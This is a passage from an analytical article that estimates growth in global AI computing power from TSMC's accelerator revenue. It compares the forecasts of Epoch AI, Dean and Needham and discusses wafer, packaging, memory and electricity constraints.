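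The two lower counts come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. JPMorgan's separate estimates of packaging demand provide a partial check. JPMorgan estimates AMD's 2025 wafer use at 52,000, close to Epoch AI's 55,000. The two differ more on Google's chips, which JPMorgan puts at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000.

Another SemiAnalysis figure is harder to reconcile with the B300 example. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of 2026's 437,000 smartphone wafers to AI would yield about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. That is about six per wafer, compared with 20 in the B300 example. Perhaps they also count the CPUs and networking chips that ship with Rubin and are made on the same 3-nanometre process. But if the Rubin GPU alone needs that much silicon, TSMC earns far more per chip than the B300 example suggests, and a given amount of revenue corresponds to far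 fewer chips.

### From chips to computing power

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power because designs differ so much, so forecasters convert to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's maximum 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the database's estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two.

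A B300 has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so 7 million B300s would be about 17 million H100-equivalents. This is too high for 2025, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the major designers' total sales up to about the start of 2026 at just over 15 million H100-equivalents. Many of the chips TSMC made in 2025 were weaker models, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, and some were still in stock at the end of the year.

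For forecasts it is easier to work with growth rates:

growth in computing power = growth in revenue × growth in performance per dollar paid to TSMC

If AI accelerator revenue grows 57% a year, in line with TSMC's guidance, and performance per dollar improves by 35% a year, computing power slightly more than doubles each year (1.57 × 1.35 ≈ 2.1).

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses the 35% annual growth rate for performance per square millimetre of silicon. Performance per dollar grows at the same rate only if TSMC's price per square millimetre stays flat. If that price rises by 10% a year, performance per dollar grows 1.23-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold, and total computing power grows 1.9-fold. After five years, computing power would be 27 times its starting level instead of 43 times.

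Dividing actual growth in computing power by growth in TSMC's revenue gives a more current figure for the second factor. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. TSMC's accelerator revenue grew about 1.74-fold in 2025. The result is 2.5 ÷ 1.74 = 1.44, with a range of 1.26 to 1.62 given the uncertainty about TSMC's revenue. Multiplying the central figure by 1.57 gives growth of about 2.3-fold a year.

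This factor already reflects TSMC's price rises, so a forecaster who uses it shouldn't adjust for them again. It is only a rough guide, because the two growth rates cover different periods and Epoch AI also counts chips that TSMC didn't make, such as Huawei's recent ones.

Performance also improves in jumps. On Dean's figures, Nvidia's B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 but uses about twice as much silicon, so its performance per square millimetre is only about 25% higher. Dean expected Rubin to double performance per square millimetre over the B200. Epoch AI says recent growth may reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Growth could therefore be well above average in a year when Rubin replaces Blackwell.

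The mix of chips can change quickly, as Google's did in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, roughly 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because a larger share were powerful models.

H100-equivalents may also understate the gain for some uses. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its index for agents also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

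### Published forecasts that use TSMC's figures

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* started from TSMC's forecast of 50% annual growth in AI servers. It subtracted an allowance for price rises, based on the upward trend in TSMC's operating margin, and estimated that the number of GPUs would grow by about 35% a year. AMD's forecast and the planned expansion of packaging and memory suggested faster growth, so Epoch AI used a range of 30% to 100%. Its median estimate was enough capacity for 100 million H100-equivalents for AI training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

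In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This rate combines the 35% gain in chip efficiency with 65% growth in chip production. For the 65%, Dean started from an expectation that packaging and memory capacity would double each year, then reduced that rate because newer chips are harder to make. Dean used TSMC's 50% forecast only as a reason not to expect packaging to expand even faster. That forecast was already out of date, since TSMC had moved to a lower rate from a higher base in January 2025.

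Dean's forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean predicted that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted just over 15 million, but its count leaves out some chip designers. However, Dean was wrong to think that wafer supply was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028.

Wccftech's *TSMC's Revenue Could Sit At $160 Billion Soon, Says Analyst* describes a 2025 model of TSMC's AI revenue by the investment bank Needham, based on demand for AI wafers. Needham forecast that this revenue would rise from $26 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2027 and $90 billion in 2029, or about 36% a year. TSMC's current guidance implies about $120 billion for 2029, from a lower starting point. Needham's lower forecast is weak evidence against the guidance, because Needham also expected total revenue of only $130 billion in 2026, while TSMC's October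 forecast of 44% growth implies about $176 billion.

### Price rises and a changing mix

When prices rise, TSMC's revenue grows faster than its chip output. If revenue grows by 57% a year and prices by 10%, output grows by 43% (1.57 ÷ 1.10 = 1.43). Over five years, revenue would rise 9.5-fold and output only 5.9-fold.

Price rises should increase TSMC's gross margin, but other factors affect it too. The margin reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and TSMC attributed the increase mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. In the transcript of TSMC's July call, Wei said that the company doesn't raise prices suddenly, because its customers have to survive, but he added that, for gross margin, "the higher, the better".

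TSMC sometimes gives figures in wafers, which measure volume directly. According to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030*, the company projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year. That period includes the surge of 2023 and 2024, so the rate isn't comparable with guidance for 2024 to 2029, but the projection suggests that most of the growth so far came from volume.

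Revenue per chip can also rise even if TSMC's price list doesn't change. A designer that moves from 4 to 3 nanometres pays about 8% more per wafer on Epoch AI's estimates, and one that moves to CoWoS-L pays about 42% more per packaging wafer. Larger packages also raise revenue per chip, because fewer fit on each wafer.

TSMC's accelerator revenue can also understate chip output if another company does the packaging. In the example above, packaging makes up more than half of TSMC's revenue from a B300, and without it TSMC would earn only about $1,000 on the chip. Other companies already do some of this packaging on a small scale. Chiam and colleagues write that Nvidia has used Amkor to package some H200s, and that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival technology, EMIB. Wei said in July that he welcomed the alternatives because they would let TSMC sell more wafers.

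### Other manufacturers and delays

Some AI chips never pass through TSMC. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won some of Tesla's chip programmes, which it shares with TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Chinese factories make chips for Huawei and others. Leaving these chips out still has only a small effect on a world total. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, a figure that includes foreign chips. If TSMC's rivals start making a larger share of AI chips, designers' sales will grow faster than TSMC's accelerator revenue.

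Nvidia's data-centre revenue is the best single check on estimates of chip output made from TSMC's revenue. Epoch AI bases its counts of Nvidia and AMD chips on the revenue those companies report, not on TSMC's figures, and it is most confident in its Nvidia numbers. The comparison works better for growth rates than for dollar amounts, because Nvidia's revenue also covers its margin, memory and networking equipment. A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's custom chips would also raise TSMC's revenue relative to Nvidia's, even if both figures were correct.

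Nvidia's revenue should also lag TSMC's by roughly a quarter, because Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. After delivery, the buyer has to install the chips and connect them to power. If the total delay is six months and revenue is growing by 57% a year, the computing power coming online is about 20% less than one would estimate from TSMC's current sales.

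TSMC's revenue also includes sales of chips that aren't running in data centres. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. Nvidia had also written off some 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the US restricted their export in April 2025. A forecaster would see this kind of problem in Nvidia's inventory, which stood at $21.4 billion in January 2026.

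### What could hold back output

Advanced wafers became the main limit in 2026. They were plentiful in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity. Then all the main accelerator families began moving to 3 nanometres at once. Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips, including CPUs and networking, to take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't add capacity quickly because it first has to build more cleanroom space, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two years.

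Until 2027, TSMC can increase its AI revenue partly by shifting wafers from phones and PCs to AI chips. Once AI chips take 86% of the output, there are few wafers left to shift, and further growth has to come from new factories, newer processes or higher prices. TSMC is adding three 3-nanometre factories and converting 5-nanometre tools. It has also projected that capacity for its 2-nanometre and A16 processes will grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, The Standard reports, and Wei said in July that the plan had since grown. He said the gap between demand and supply was very big but wouldn't say how big.

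Sources disagree about how tight packaging capacity is. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025 and about 85% of it later that year. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described capacity as tight but easing. Four months later, Wei said it was tight enough to limit customers' growth. He is better placed to know, and his remark is more recent. The year-end figures that Epoch AI collected imply average growth in capacity of about 58% in 2026, almost the same as the guidance for accelerator revenue.

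High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a separate risk because TSMC doesn't make the memory dies. Even if TSMC's forecast is right about wafers, an HBM shortage would reduce the number of finished chips by leaving designers with processor dies they can't package. The four designers used about 97% of the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2025. Each new generation of accelerator also tends to need more. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100. According to Chiam and colleagues, memory makers now have less reason to switch production to HBM because ordinary memory has become about as profitable.

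The supply of electricity limits when chips can start running more than it limits how many TSMC sells. But forecasts of chip supply feed into forecasts of electricity demand, and assuming a low growth rate for chips can make those demand forecasts misleading. London Economics International (2025) assumed that AI chip output would grow by 10.7% a year and concluded that new chips could add only 63 gigawatts of data-centre demand worldwide from 2025 to 2030. US grid forecasts alone projected 57 gigawatts, so the firm judged those forecasts not credible.

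It did not use TSMC's guidance. After subtracting 10% price growth, that guidance implies that chip output grows by 43% a year. If that growth continued to 2030 from the same starting point, the world total would be about 140 gigawatts. The US would then need about 40% of the new chips, which is less than its current share of global chip demand, instead of more than 90%.
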